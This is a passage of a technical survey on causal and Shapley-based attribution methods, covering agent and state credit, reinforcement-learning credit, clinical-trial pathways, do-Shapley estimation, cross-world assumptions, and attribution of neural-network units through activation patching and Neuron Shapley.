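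#### Dividing the agents' part

A Shapley value divides the 0.374 between the agents. The value of a set of agents is the effect when only those agents respond to the change and the others repeat their actual actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues justify this division with the usual Shapley properties, but replace linearity with the requirement that an agent's share never falls when the amount it adds to every set of other agents rises.

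The averaging is necessary because the agents' separate effects often do not add up to their joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and selected 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. The shares also changed sensibly with the clinician's trust in the AI. As trust rose, the clinician overrode the AI less often and received a smaller share, which fell to zero when the clinician never overrode it.

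They suggest using the result to assign blame. We might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond later. If we leave out the AI's part, the clinician in the example would get 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10 instead of all of it. That percentage is only as meaningful as the way the effect was divided, including the decision to count the interaction as an effect on the patient.

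Inherited influence also matters for the agents' shares. In a second environment, a language model acts as a planner and tells two simulated robots which objects to collect and deliver. Triantafyllou and colleagues force one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responds by sending that robot to a different destination. The planner still gets a share of zero because, they explain, it can't affect the environment directly. The robot gets the whole agent-specific effect, even though it went to the new destination because the planner told it to. The method credits the robot because it sets each responding agent's actions to what they would have been in the full counterfactual, where the robot has already received the new instruction. This resembles marginal Shapley values, which credit a feature for its whole value wherever that value came from. Someone who wants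 to know whose decision changed the destination would need a different value function.

#### Dividing the states' part

Triantafyllou and colleagues use intrinsic causal contribution to divide the patient's part of the effect among the patient's states. They consider the difference in outcome between the mixed story and the full counterfactual. Going through the states in time order, they calculate how much the variance of this difference falls when they learn the noise terms of each state and of the actions taken in it. They then divide the patient's part in proportion to these reductions. Because time fixes the order, they don't average over orders. In the sepsis example, nearly all of the patient's part goes to the state at step 13.

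This division assumes that a state's share of the uncertainty about an effect is also its share of the effect's average size, but the two shares can be completely different. Suppose one state always passes on a change of 10, and a later state adds 1 or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average effect is 10 and all of it comes from the earlier state, but the method assigns the full 10 to the later state because all the variance comes from there. The method also can't give a state a share with the opposite sign to the total, even if that state partly offsets the effect. If nothing is random, the variance is zero and the method doesn't divide the effect.

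The environment with the planner shows the same problem. The robot that carries the green object crosses four cells with random penalties, and later cells get lower scores. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty about the earlier penalties. In their list of rewards, the four penalties have the same average and differ only in how widely they vary. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which counterfactual state to estimate more precisely, since one or two states often account for most of the uncertainty. They are less suitable for measuring how much each state contributed to the outcome.

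### Credit for single actions

In 2026, two further papers combined Shapley averaging with effects of named changes. The first, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and has to find out which of its actions led to them. It treats the actions in one observed run as players. The value of a set of actions is the observed reward minus the reward that would have followed if a baseline policy had chosen those actions instead. The baseline can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or, during training, the agent's own policy.

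One of their examples separates skill from luck. An agent's first action chooses between two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the other, a coin flip determines the reward. Suppose these are the only two actions, the baseline chooses each at random, and the agent wins on the skill branch. Replacing only the first action lowers the expected reward by 0.25, because half of the time the agent ends up on the luck branch. Replacing only the last action lowers it by 0.5, and so does replacing both. The credits are:

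First action: ½·0.25 + ½·(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125  
Last action: ½·0.5 + ½·(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375

On the luck branch, both actions get zero on average over the coin flip. Li and colleagues report that none of the earlier methods they compared assigns the correct credit to both actions.

They require that an action get credit if and only if it causes the outcome, and that its credit grow with its effect and with how probable the baseline alternatives are. Their method credits single actions, as a contribution measure does, but it compares them with a named policy and uses the noise from the observed run, as a counterfactual effect does.

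An action's credit depends on how much of the noise the simulation keeps. Li and colleagues assume independent noise for each combination of state and action, so their simulation reuses an observed result only while the state and action match the observed run, and draws a new result once they differ. On the luck branch, the last action gets a credit of about 0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss, because a different action would have triggered a new coin flip. If the same coin flip decided the reward whatever the agent did, the credit would be zero in both cases.

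The running example shows the same effect if we treat X1 and X2 as two successive actions, their equations as the agent's policy and f as the reward. Replacing X1 puts the agent in a new state, so the simulation also draws a new N2 and the expected reward falls from 7 to 0. Replacing only X2 lowers it to 3. The credits are ½·7 + ½·(7 − 4) = 5 for X1 and 2 for X2. If we instead keep N2 = 2 when replacing X1, the expected reward falls only to 4, and the credits are 3 for X1 and 4 for X2. Li and colleagues' assumption can therefore reverse which of two actions gets more credit for a particular result, although, as they correctly point out, it doesn't restrict the environment's behaviour or change the best policy.

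They prove that training on these credits leaves the best policy unchanged, and report that their agents learned tasks that earlier methods learned much more slowly or not at all. These results are good evidence that the credits help an agent learn, but not that they correctly explain a single run, because errors that cancel on average need not harm learning.

### Credit for disease transitions

The second paper, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses the LEADER clinical trial, which randomly assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to liraglutide or a placebo and followed them for up to five years. Patients could die without an earlier vascular event, after a major cardiovascular event, after a microvascular event (damage to small blood vessels), or after both in either order. These five paths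 to death are built from seven possible transitions between states.

Each transition has a hazard, the risk that it happens at a given moment to a patient who has not yet made it. Deng and colleagues imagine patients who have the liraglutide group's hazards for some transitions and the placebo group's for the rest. They can switch the hazards for a single transition, all transitions into one event, or all transitions along one path, and calculate how the risk of death changes.

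These effects do not generally add up to the total. Suppose that 40% of untreated patients have a heart attack, that half of those die, and that 10% of the others die too. The risk of death is 26%. A drug that halves all three risks lowers it to 9%, a fall of 17 percentage points. Halving only the two risks on the path through a heart attack lowers it by 13 points, and halving only the risk of dying without one lowers it by 3. The remaining point comes from combining the changes, because when fewer patients have heart attacks, more benefit from the lower risk of dying without one. Deng and colleagues therefore also define a Shapley version, which averages over the orders of switching. Here it assigns 13.5 points to the heart-attack path and 3.5 to the other.

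The path effects of Deng and colleagues differ from the path-specific effects of Avin and colleagues. Two of the five paths begin with a cardiovascular event, and one of them then passes through a microvascular event. Switching the first transition for one of these paths also changes how many patients take the other. A path-specific effect would separate the two, but it would require some variables to take their treated and untreated values at the same time. Deng and colleagues avoid this conflict by changing the transition for everyone, but their effects then describe a hypothetical population rather than an intervention on a biological mechanism.

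They conclude that liraglutide lowered mortality mainly by preventing major cardiovascular events. Switching the hazard of a first cardiovascular event lowered the risk of death, whereas switching only the hazards of death had no detectable effect. This result about single transitions may be more useful to a doctor than a division of the total effect, because it suggests where the drug acts. The Shapley version is better for reporting percentages of the benefit that add up to 100.

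### Credit for variables that are not causes

In September 2026, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, made a more serious charge against causal Shapley values, that they can credit variables with no causal role for the target. Their example is a chain with normal noise:

X has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25  
M = X + noise with variance 0.1  
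Y = M + noise with variance 0.1

Each of the three variables, X, M and Y, serves in turn as the target and is predicted from the other two. For M, the best predictor is 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. When all three variables equal 1, the causal Shapley value of Y is 0.125, although Y has no effect on M. For X, the best predictor uses only M, which has a causal Shapley value of 0.357 although it has no effect on X.

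The calculation is correct, but the object of the explanation is the predictor, not the variable it predicts. The program that predicts M takes Y as an input, so changing Y does change its output. If we apply the do-Shapley value of Jung and colleagues to the real variables, the backward credit disappears:

| Target | Causal Shapley for the predictor | do-Shapley for the variable itself |
|---|---|---|
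| Y | X: 0.25, M: 0.25 | X: 0.25, M: 0.25 |
| M | X: 0.375, Y: 0.125 | X: 0.5, Y: 0 |
| X | M: 0.357, Y: 0 | M: 0, Y: 0 |

This part of the criticism is therefore about a change of target between the effect on the program's output and the effect on the real variable, as with the carbohydrates in the diabetes example. The two are easy to confuse because the word "causal" in the name could refer to either.

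Urbaniak and colleagues also object that X and M get equal shares for Y, although M acts on Y directly and X acts only through M. The split by Heskes and colleagues does distinguish them, because X's 0.25 is entirely indirect and M's is entirely direct. The tie also depends on the chosen case, since if M were 1.2, M would get 0.45 and X would still get 0.25. Urbaniak and colleagues want the more direct cause to rank higher, but acknowledge that this is a convention and that the opposite ranking would be equally principled.

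Their next objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that every causal Shapley value is zero when all three variables equal their mean of 0.5, even though X and M still cause Y. Urbaniak and colleagues agree that the zeros correctly divide the outcome's departure from the average, but say that responsibility for the actual outcome is a different question. Their own measure, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), compares how far the outcome would move from its actual value if a suspected cause changed with how far it would move if that cause kept its actual value. In this case, the basic version of PCI gives 0.154 to X and 0.189 to M. Unlike Shapley values, these scores are not shares of a fixed total.

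The best case for a separate measure of responsibility is the example of a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Intuitively, her gender is the reason, because the bank never looked at her credit. But changing only her gender would not have helped, since a man with bad credit fails the check, and neither would changing only her credit.

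In the version used for calculations, the bank also checks some women. The probability of a loan is 0 for a woman with bad credit, 0.18 for a woman with good credit, 0.045 for a man with bad credit and 0.9 for a man with good credit. The Shapley values for Alice's rejection are 0.174 for credit and 0.107 for gender. Gender and credit are independent and neither affects the other, so the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are equal. Explaining the loan instead of a predictor would not change these values.

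PCI can reverse the ranking by holding some facts of the actual case fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan in the simple version of the story. This natural direct effect, with failing the check as the mediator, is 1 even though the total effect of gender is 0. When such facts may be held fixed, PCI gives gender 0.263 and credit 0.199. Otherwise, it gives gender 0.210 and credit 0.240, the same ranking as the Shapley values. The intuitive answer therefore depends on knowing which route was active, and the analyst has to decide which facts may be held fixed.

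The Shapley ranking also correctly shows which change would have improved Alice's chance of a loan more. Better credit alone would have raised it to 0.18, while being a man with the same bad credit would have raised it only to 0.045. An adviser who wants to improve her chances at this bank should therefore start with her credit, but a court deciding why the bank rejected her should look at the path through which her gender led to the rejection.

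## What must be known, and what it costs to compute

The examples so far came with their equations, so we could calculate every measure exactly. A company with customer records has no such equations. How much it has to assume depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it needs besides data |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | The program |
| Conditional Shapley | The program, and the distribution of the features given any subset of them |
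| Causal Shapley | The program and at least a partial causal order |
| do-Shapley | A causal graph from which the effects can be worked out |
| Natural and path-specific effects, on average | A graph, and assumptions about how the same person would fare under different conditions |
| ICC over all orders, effects in a single case | The structural equations, or enough about them to recover the noise |

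An experiment could in principle check the assumptions in the third and fourth rows. No experiment can fully check those in the last two.

### The program and the data

We compute a marginal value v(S) by taking the rows of the dataset, overwriting the features in S with the values to be explained, running the program on each row and averaging the results. This requires no model of the features. The difficulty is the number of sets, which doubles with every added feature, from 128 for seven features to more than a million for twenty.

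Software therefore usually samples the sets. The Shapley value is also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem like the one in the approximation axiom, where a set of s out of n features has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With seven features, a set of one or six weighs ten times as much as a set of three or four. KernelSHAP draws sets in proportion to these weights and solves the smaller problem. Jullum and colleagues describe two improvements in their *shapr* package: drawing each set together with its complement, and correcting the weights for the chance that a set is never drawn. In earlier experiments by two of them, the combination matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the sets.

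Conditional values take more computation because each set has its own conditional distribution. We can draw the missing features from an estimate of that distribution or train a regression that predicts the program's output from the features in S. In one demonstration, *shapr* explained 146 days of bicycle rentals in 9.8 seconds, using 40 of the 128 sets. Forty sets were too few for some days. On the second day, for example, the share of temperature was −585 rentals, with an estimated standard deviation of 419.

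### A partial causal order

Causal Shapley values need the distribution of the unfixed features after an intervention fixes the others. If we know the full causal graph and there are no hidden common causes, we can go through the features in causal order and draw each unfixed one from its distribution given its direct causes, whether those were fixed or drawn. Few users know the full graph, so Heskes and colleagues use a chain graph, which puts features into groups. Arrows run from earlier groups to later ones, and undirected lines join the features within a group.

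Let τ be a group, pa(τ) the groups that act on it, S the fixed features and R the rest. The distribution of R after the intervention is a product with one factor per group. The factor depends on why the features in the group vary together:

- If a hidden common cause explains it: P(X_τ∩R | X_pa(τ)∩R, x_pa(τ)∩S)
- If the features affect one another: P(X_τ∩R | X_pa(τ)∩R, x_pa(τ)∩S, x_τ∩S)

Only the last term differs. The unfixed members of a group respond to the fixed ones when the features affect one another, but not when a hidden cause links them. Suppose we put X1 and X2 from the running example into one group and fix X2 = 3. With a hidden common cause, X1 keeps its mean of 0 and v({X2}) is 6. With mutual influence, the mean of X1 rises to 1.5 and v({X2}) is 7.5. Both factors are ordinary conditional distributions, so we can estimate them from observational data.

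For example, to compute v for temperature alone in the bicycle study, we draw a day count, then a season given the day count, and then the other weather variables given the day count, the season and the fixed temperature.

In this application, the two seasonal variables are the sine and cosine of the same date, and Heskes and colleagues attribute their dependence to a hidden common cause. Fixing the cosine at its value for 1 January therefore leaves the sine free to vary, and the program receives combinations that match no day of the year. The day count determines the season exactly, but the normal approximation they use captures only linear dependence, and there is little of it between the day count and the season over two full years. The approximation therefore treats the season as largely unpredictable from the day count. Heskes and colleagues mention more flexible estimates as alternatives.

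The formula also assumes that no hidden cause affects features in two different groups. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) describes the partial order as a way to avoid dealing with hidden common causes.

In *shapr*, the user supplies the causal order, states which groups have hidden common causes and chooses between symmetric and asymmetric values. All three options are off by default. According to Heskes and colleagues, causal values take no more computation than conditional ones, although both can take considerably more than marginal values. Asymmetric values need fewer feature sets, because a feature can enter a set only after all earlier groups are complete. For the bicycle data, this reduces the number of sets from 128 to 20.

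### Which graphs allow a do-Shapley value

When the target is a program's output, hidden causes can link the features to one another but not to the target, since the output depends only on the inputs. When the target is an outcome in the world, hidden causes can also link the features to the target. In the simulated streaming company, for example, customers' unrecorded need for the product affects both discount and renewal, and discount also affects renewal directly.

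*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses two sets of equations to show why records can't determine the effect of X under this pattern. Let U be hidden noise and E be independent noise. In both sets X = U, but Y = X − U + E in the first and Y = E in the second. Since X always equals U in the records, Y equals E in both, and no number of records can distinguish them. But setting X to 1 gives Y a mean of 1 in the first set and 0 in the second.

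Computing a do-Shapley value requires knowing the effect of setting each possible subset of features. Existing algorithms can decide whether the records and causal graph determine the effect of setting any one subset, but running them on every subset takes exponential time. Jung and colleagues show that all the do-Shapley values can be computed if no feature is linked by a chain of hidden common causes to a variable it directly affects. This condition is quicker to check, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of features.

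Here is a graph that passes. V1 and V3 share a hidden common cause, both affect V2, and all three affect Y. The hidden cause links V1 only to V3, which is not an effect of V1. To find the effect of setting V1, we leave V3 at its ordinary distribution, let V2 respond to both, and average the expected outcome:

E[Y | do(v1)] = Σ E[Y | v1, v2, v3] · P(v2 | v1, v3) · P(v3)

The sum runs over the values of V2 and V3. The discount example fails the test because the hidden need links discount directly to renewal, its effect.

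Failing the test does not always mean that the values are out of reach. Take a chain A → B → C → Y, with one hidden cause acting on A and C and another on A and Y. Together these link C to its direct effect Y, so the test fails. Yet we can find the effect of setting B by adjusting for A, and once B is set, the relation between C and Y is purely causal. This gives the effect of C:

P(y | do(c)) = P(c, y | do(b)) / P(c | do(b))

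*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that if the records and graph determine the effect of setting each single feature, they also determine the effect of setting any set of features. The proof shows that any graph structure that prevents us from computing the effect of a set also prevents us from computing the effect of at least one single feature, which either belongs to the set or influences the outcome only through it. With 20 features, an analyst therefore runs the full identification algorithm 20 times instead of up to a million.

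An individual share can be computable even when some single-feature effects are not, contrary to another part of the theorem. Suppose that sales calls are random and affect renewal only through interactions, while a hidden trait raises both interactions and renewal. We then can't compute the effect of setting interactions. But once interactions are set, also setting calls makes no difference, so the unknown quantity cancels out of calls' share. That share is half the difference between the expected renewal of customers with that number of calls and the overall average. The interactions' share remains unknown.

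### Three estimators

Even with a suitable graph, analysts have to estimate the effects from limited data. Jung and colleagues develop three methods, which a small example can illustrate. Half of a company's customers are heavy users and half are light users. The company called 80% of the heavy users, of whom 90% renewed, and 20% of the light users, of whom 50% renewed. If it had called everyone, 70% would have renewed. Among the customers it called, the rate is 82%, because most of them are heavy users.

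- Weighting counts each called customer in inverse proportion to the probability of a call, so a heavy user counts 1.25 times and a light user 5 times. The weighted rate is 70%.
- Regression predicts the renewal rate after a call for every customer, called or not, and averages 90% and 50%.
- The doubly robust method starts with the regression and adds the weighted average of its errors among the called customers.

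Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 82% for everyone. The weighted errors are +8 points for heavy users and −32 for light users. Their average is −12, which corrects the estimate to 70%. If the weights are wrong but the regression is right, the errors average zero and the estimate is again 70%. If both are wrong, for instance because the regression predicts 82% for everyone and the weights assume equal call probabilities, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 82%.

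The error of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in its two parts. If 16 times as much data halves the error in each part, it cuts the product to a quarter, which is the usual rate for a simple average. Jung and colleagues also fit the weights and regressions on one half of the records and evaluate them on the other, to reduce bias from overfitting by flexible models. They average the shares over randomly drawn feature orders.

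Jung and colleagues tested the methods on simulated outcomes with three features and three graphs: the one above with a hidden common cause, one without hidden causes, and one in which the features don't affect one another. For each, they generated 50 sets of samples with sizes from 100 to 1,000 and used 20 random orders. All three methods did about equally well when no errors were introduced. When they added errors that shrank slowly as the sample size grew, the doubly robust method converged faster than the others and varied least. It also converged when they misspecified either the regression or the weights.

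Even with a correct graph, the doubly robust estimates recover the order of the features well but not perfectly. Their rank correlations with the true do-Shapley values were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for the three graphs, whereas conditional values reached at most 0.52. With three features, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.8 corresponds to such a swap in 40% of the rankings, if no ranking had a larger error.

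Double robustness protects only against errors in the regression or the weights, not against a wrong graph. The estimators work in general only for the last two kinds of graph. Jung and colleagues know of no estimator that works for every graph that passes their test, and could include the first graph because its formula happens to have a convenient form.

### One model for all the effects

Deriving a formula for each set and fitting separate models for its terms quickly becomes impractical. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* replaces the formulas with a single trained structural causal model. An estimand is the formula that expresses an effect in terms of ordinary data, and the method is "estimand-agnostic" because the analyst never needs to write it down. The steps are:

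1. Choose a flexible model, such as a neural network, for each variable's equation, following the assumed graph.
2. Train it until it reproduces the joint distribution of the records.
3. To find v(S), fix the features in S, generate many cases from the altered model and average the outcome.

The learned equations may differ from the real ones. The estimated effect of an intervention is still correct if the graph and the records determine it, because every model with the right graph and the right distribution then gives the same answer. This guarantee covers only the effects of interventions, so two trained networks that fit the records equally well could give different values for ICC computed over all orders.

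In 30 simulations of 1,000 cases each, models that fitted the distribution better also gave more accurate shares. A linear model did poorly, while two flexible types of network came close to the true shares. But the flexible models have no doubly robust guarantee, and an error in an early equation can carry over into later ones.

The method can also attribute part of the outcome in a single case to noise. The do-Shapley shares add up to an expected outcome, which may differ from the actual one. If the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and no hidden cause affects it, the noise gets exactly the difference between the actual and expected outcome, and the features' shares don't change. In the running example, if f had its own noise and came out at 7.5, the noise would get 0.5.

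#### Skipping redundant interventions

Many interventions have the same effect. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once we have set B, so the four sets of features have only three different values. The 2025 method reduces each set to the features that still matter and stores the result for reuse. On random graphs with up to 20 features, this was about ten times faster than computing every value from scratch, and twice as fast as storing values without reducing the sets.

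The gain was smaller for a simulated case with 100 features and 1,000 random orders. Training took 16 seconds and the explanation took 21 minutes 14 seconds, compared with 26 minutes 1 second without storage. The average estimation error was about 0.00027. With so many features, random orders seldom produce the same set twice, so fewer stored results can be reused.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* goes further by finding all the different values systematically. For each group of equivalent sets, it identifies the smallest and the largest. The version of the running example with an exact copy K of X1 shows how this works. Setting X1 and K together has the same effect as setting K alone, and adding X1 to K and X2 changes nothing either. That leaves six different values among the eight sets:

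| Sets with equal effects | v(S) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| X1 | 3 |
| K; X1 and K | 3 |
| X2 | 6 |
| X1 and X2 | 7 |
| K and X2; all three | 7 |

(Some rows have equal values because of these particular equations, but the graph alone doesn't guarantee it.) The algorithm computes each row's value once and multiplies it by the combined Shapley weight of the row's sets. It starts with the set of all features and removes them one at a time, so that each step leads to the largest set of some row. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of rows, which grows linearly with the number of features when the graph is a chain but reaches 2ⁿ in the worst case.

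If there are too many rows, a sampling version evaluates as many as the computing budget allows, without repeating any. On graphs learned from 156 real datasets, its error fell to the limit of computer arithmetic once the budget covered all the rows. The best general-purpose samplers still had noticeable errors with twice that budget. The experiment treated the learned graphs and equations as the truth, so it tested the accuracy of the computation, not whether the shares describe real causes.

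Neither shortcut helps if every feature acts directly on the target, because setting one feature then never makes another irrelevant. A predictive program that uses all its listed features meets this condition, so the shortcuts mainly reduce computation for real-world outcomes and for programs with few direct inputs.

### Assumptions across counterfactual worlds

Average natural effects are easy to compute for a program's output, even though they rely on nested counterfactuals that nobody can observe. We draw X2 from its distribution under the old value of X1, run f on each draw with the new value of X1, and average the outputs. This works because f has no noise of its own, so the same inputs give the same output for everyone.

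People differ in ways the records don't show, and those differences affect outcomes such as renewal. The usual solution is to assume cross-world independence, meaning that a person's outcome under one set of conditions is independent of the value their mediator would have under another. Independent noise terms guarantee this. But no one can be in both situations at once, and experiments may be unable to show that the assumption is false.

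In the earlier example, customers always know about an offer after a call, and half the time without one. They renew with probability 0.8 if they know and 0.2 if they don't, and we assume that experiments give the same two rates whether or not the company calls. Under cross-world independence, customers who got a call but kept the knowledge they would have had without it would renew with probability ½·0.8 + ½·0.2 = 0.5. That is also the renewal rate without a call, so the natural direct effect is 0.

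Now suppose that, after a call, the customers who would have heard of the offer anyway all renew if informed, and none renew if kept uninformed. Of the others, 60% renew if informed and 40% if uninformed. The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, so every experiment on calls and knowledge gives the same results as before. But the nested outcome now has a probability of ½·1 + ½·0.4 = 0.7, which makes the direct effect 0.2. Swapping the two groups' renewal rates makes it −0.2.

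Without cross-world independence, we know only that the direct effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2. These bounds are sharp, meaning that each end is consistent with all the evidence, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them. The natural indirect effect is exactly 0.3 with or without this assumption, because everyone who gets a call knows about the offer, and an experiment can inform customers without calling them. The company can therefore be sure that informing people works, but it can't tell whether the call itself helps.

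#### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects can remain undetermined even when all noise terms are independent. In the AZT example, pneumonia had to take its new value on one route and its old value on another. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who tells two incompatible stories. The effect then depends on how often each pair of old and new values occurs in the same person.

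A variation on the running example shows the problem. Suppose X3 is a copy of X2, f = X2·X3, and X1 changes from −1 to 1. If we open the arrow from X2 to f but block the one from X2 to X3, f multiplies the new value of X2 by the old one.

With the original equation, the new value is 1 + N2 and the old value is −1 + N2, and their product averages 0. In the altered version, where N2 enters with a minus sign whenever X1 is negative, the old value is −1 − N2 and the product averages −2. Before the change, f averages 2 under both equations, so the path-specific effect is −2 with the original equation and −4 with the altered one, and we cannot determine by experiment which is correct.

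#### Noise monotonicity

One solution is to assume, as Saha and colleagues do for ICC, that every variable increases with its own noise term. For a continuous variable, a case then keeps its rank when the variable's causes change. X2 = 3 is at about the 98th percentile among cases with X1 = 1, because N2 is two standard deviations above its mean. If X1 had been −1, X2 would have been 1, the value at the same percentile among cases with X1 = −1. The assumption therefore rules out the altered equation and fixes the path-specific effect at −2.

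The assumption also reduces the range in the renewal example to a single value. For each state of knowledge, equally many customers renew with and without a call. If renewal depends on a single noise term and always rises with it, the same customers must renew in both cases, so the direct effect is 0. The assumption is false if some customers renew because of a call and others cancel because of one. In that case, it is more honest to report the range of −0.2 to 0.2 than to report 0.

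### Rankings when features nearly coincide

Most users of these measures look first at which feature comes out on top. This can be the least reliable part of the result when features are closely correlated, however precisely we compute the shares. Suppose that X2 is X1 plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Two training runs on slightly different samples might produce two programs, one returning 3·X1 and the other 3·X2. Their predictions are almost equally good, and a Lasso model could easily end up as either. For a case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.1, the shares of X1 and X2 are:

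| | Program 3·X1 | Program 3·X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3.3 |
| Conditional | 1.37 and 1.63 | 1.5 and 1.8 |
| Causal | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.8 |
| Asymmetric | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0.3 |

We might want a ranking to reflect which feature each program uses, to stay the same when retraining produces an equally good program, and to put any two features in order. No method can do all three here. To reflect which feature each program uses, the ranking must put X1 first for one program and X2 first for the other, so it can't stay the same. A tie would avoid that change, but it wouldn't reflect which feature each program uses or put the two features in order.

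Marginal values reflect what each program computes, so their ranking reverses between the two programs. Conditional values keep the same ranking but put X2 first even for the program that doesn't use it. Causal knowledge doesn't remove this conflict. Symmetric causal values also reverse their ranking, although less drastically, because X1 gets half the credit for its effect through X2. Asymmetric values stay almost the same, but only because the assumed order gives X1 nearly all the credit under both programs. The opposite order would give an equally stable ranking with X2 first.

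do-Shapley values for the real outcome don't depend on which program the training produced. There the difficulty is one of estimation. To separate the effects of X1 and X2, we need cases in which the two differ, and here they hardly ever do. In a linear regression, estimating the two coefficients as precisely as with independent features would take about a hundred times as many records. The effect of setting X1 and letting X2 follow is much easier to estimate, because the records are full of cases where exactly that happened.

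## Contributions of a network's internal features

Most of these assumptions are unnecessary for explaining a trained neural network. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its weights specify exactly how each unit computes its value, called its activation, from earlier units, so we know the structural equations. These equations have no unknown noise terms because all variation comes from the input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a network as a complete causal graph over which researchers have full control. They can read any activation, replace it and run the rest of the network on the new value.

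We can compute nested counterfactuals in a network by running it on two inputs and copying an activation from one run into the other. A recanting witness doesn't prevent this, because we can send a unit's new activation to one later unit and its old activation to another. We can also compare an attribution with the measured effect of changing the unit.

### Units, replacement values and inputs

Researchers have to choose which units to study, because the network's equations don't determine this. A neuron is the smallest candidate. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, researchers often study attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. A third candidate is a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a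 time. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

To remove a unit, we also have to choose a value to replace its activation. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 and is 6 on the current input, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of activation. Replacing the activation with zero changes the output by 6, while replacing it with the average changes the output by 1. A third option is to copy the activation from another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that copying is better because zeros and averages take the network too far from activations that really occur. In an example that Mueller cites, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces, so using the average raises the same problem as the licensed child.

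The units we find by replacing activations depend on which inputs we compare. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If we copy activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", we find units that process information about the landmark. If we copy them from a run on the Italian translation of the original prompt, we find units that represent the language. Either way, we miss units that respond in the same way to both prompts, even if the model needs them to answer.

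### Average effects and Shapley values of neurons

An early causal measure for networks comes from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*. They define the average causal effect of setting an input neuron xᵢ to a value α as

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over the values xᵢ might be set to, with all values in its range equally likely by default. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs don't cause one another, so the first term is the value function of marginal Shapley values, evaluated for a single feature. Hidden neurons get no scores, because the method substitutes their equations into the output's equation.

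These effects need not add up to the prediction's difference from its average. Take the function with the product, X1 + 2·X2 + X1·X2, and suppose that each input's range is centred on 0. Setting X1 to 1 has an effect of 1, and setting X2 to 3 has an effect of 6. These sum to 7, although the prediction is 9 above its average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they want to measure each input's causal strength, not to divide the output. A later paper, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), allows inputs to affect one another and defines their direct and indirect effects.

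In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) gave each hidden unit a share of the network's accuracy. They studied image classifiers, whose hidden units are filters that look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. The value of a set of filters is the network's accuracy when every other filter is fixed at its average output. They did not retrain the network after removing filters.

The classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 such filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders and removed the filters one at a time. To save time, they stopped each order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Removing the ten filters with the largest shares lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These results are good evidence that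 the method finds a group of filters that matters, but they don't test how it divides credit within the group.

Neuron Shapley is a causal measure in the sense of Heskes and colleagues, because the remaining units respond to the removal of earlier ones. In the running example, suppose X1 and X2 are units, N2 stays at 2, and a removed unit's activation is replaced with its mean of 0. With X1 alone, f is 1. With X2 alone, f is 4, because X2 falls to 2 without the input from X1. With both, f is 7. The shares are ½·1 + ½·(7 − 4) = 2 for X1 and ½·4 + ½·(7 − 1) = 5 for X2, the same as the causal Shapley values. The match is exact here because the model is linear.

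Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended this approach to a large language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which has 256 subnetworks called experts. They computed each expert's contribution to arithmetic by sampling 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. They then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some experts removed. Removing the 70 experts with the smallest contributions lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. Dixit and colleagues caution that the shares measure what a unit contributes but not how, and that individual shares cannot be used to identify redundant units.

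### Activation patching and path patching

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's output. It studies gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model, and finds larger bias effects in larger versions. The basic technique is now called activation patching, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as a practical application of causal mediation analysis.

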